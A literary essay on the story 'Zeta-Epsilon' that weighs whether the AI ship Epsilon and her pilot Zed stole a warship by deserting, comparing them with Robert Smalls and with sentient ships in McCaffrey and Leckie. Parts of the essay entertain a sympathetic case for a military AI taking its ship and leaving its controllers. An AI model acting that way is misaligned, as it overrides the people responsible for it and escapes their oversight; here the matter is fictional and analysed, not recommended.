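If Epsilon is equipment, Zed ends the story as a deserter who has stolen a military computer and the warship that carries it. If she is a person, nobody could own her, so she left rather than being stolen. Taking her against her will would still be abduction, and Epsilon had told Zed to stay away. But Harris describes them as going off together in freedom, and Epsilon, as the navigator, could presumably have refused to navigate if she objected.

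Even if Epsilon is a person, she and Zed wouldn't automatically be entitled to the ship. Murphy writes that Epsilon's sphere is the size of a bedroom. That is too big for Zed to carry, so they needed this ship or another one, and necessity is at least an excuse. Brown, however, gives the ship's name as M.K.S. *Epsilon* and describes it as an AI spaceship. If the ship is her body, she took nothing that wasn't hers. Either way, there was probably a crew, since Epsilon talks to a second shift officer, and leaving with them aboard would be harder to excuse than taking the ship.

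A real pilot did something similar in May 1862. Robert Smalls, an enslaved man who steered the Confederate transport *Planter*, took the ship out of Charleston harbour with his family and several others aboard and surrendered it to the Union navy. Under Confederate law he had stolen a ship and a number of people, including himself. Congress awarded him and his crew prize money for the ship. Hardly anyone today would say he stole the people, whatever they think about his taking the ship.

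The military could argue that Zed owed it service because it had paid for Epsilon and for the device in his head. Governments sometimes ask pilots to serve for several years in return for expensive training, but those pilots agree to the bargain, and their obligation ends. Zed was a baby when his obligation began, and his need to fake his death suggests that it had no end and that he was not free to resign.

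A faked death doesn't prove that the military thought of Zed as property, since conscripts also desert and an army at war may refuse to release volunteers. But a conscript can usually expect to go home when the war ends. Epsilon's whole design depended on having Zed, so it is hard to see when the military would have let him go. He held an officer's rank but had about as little freedom to leave as the ship's equipment. His name also sounds a little like a part number. Zeta follows Epsilon in the Greek alphabet, as if his parents had named him as the next item after her.

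Dying was also a way out only for Zed. Epsilon couldn't step out of an airlock and let everyone assume she was dead. She could get him out but had no such plan for herself, which may be why she told him not to come back.

### Two older ships

Science fiction joined humans to ships long before Kim did. In Uncanny Magazine's interview *Yoon Ha Lee*, the novelist named several favourite sentient ships, including those in Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* (1969) and Ann Leckie's trilogy beginning with *Ancillary Justice* (2013).

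McCaffrey's ship has a human brain. Helva is born with a healthy mind and a severely disabled body, and her parents must choose between euthanasia and having her sealed in a metal shell to run a spaceship when she is older. They choose the shell. This is proxy consent too, but it is much easier to defend than the decision Zed's parents made, because the alternative was her death. The authorities then charge Helva for her care and training, and she works off the debt by flying missions. The debt is unfair because she never agreed to it, but it is finite, and she can leave once she has paid it. Zed has no debt to pay off, so he can't buy his way out. When Helva is free to leave, she signs a new contract instead, which raises the same doubt about upbringing as Zed's return.

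Leckie's ship uses people as equipment. Andrew Liptak's *Ancillary Interview* describes the *Justice of Toren* as a warship AI that controls thousands of human bodies, called ancillaries, and survives in just one of them, Breq, after the ship is destroyed. The bodies belong to people from worlds that the Radch empire has conquered. None of them consented, and none can leave, because the process wipes out the original person. The ship isn't free either, since the empire's ruler can override its mind and forces it to kill an officer it loves.

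Kim told Myna Chang in *The Spare Moments* that she was reading *Ancillary Justice* at nineteen. This doesn't prove that the novel influenced "Zeta-Epsilon", but Harris's cynical reading would make Zed something like an ancillary, a body through which a ship acts. Zed is far from being one, though, because he can argue with Epsilon and go against her wishes.

Leckie told Liptak that while she was writing the novel, someone at a convention used the phrase "the colonized mind", and it struck her as relevant. The phrase arguably fits Zed better than an ancillary, who has no mind left to colonise. The military got to Zed before he could talk, and used someone he loved to keep him. In the last book of Leckie's trilogy, Breq argues that AIs are a people in their own right and that a treaty with powerful aliens should protect them. Zed and Epsilon apparently make no such case to anyone before they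 take the ship.
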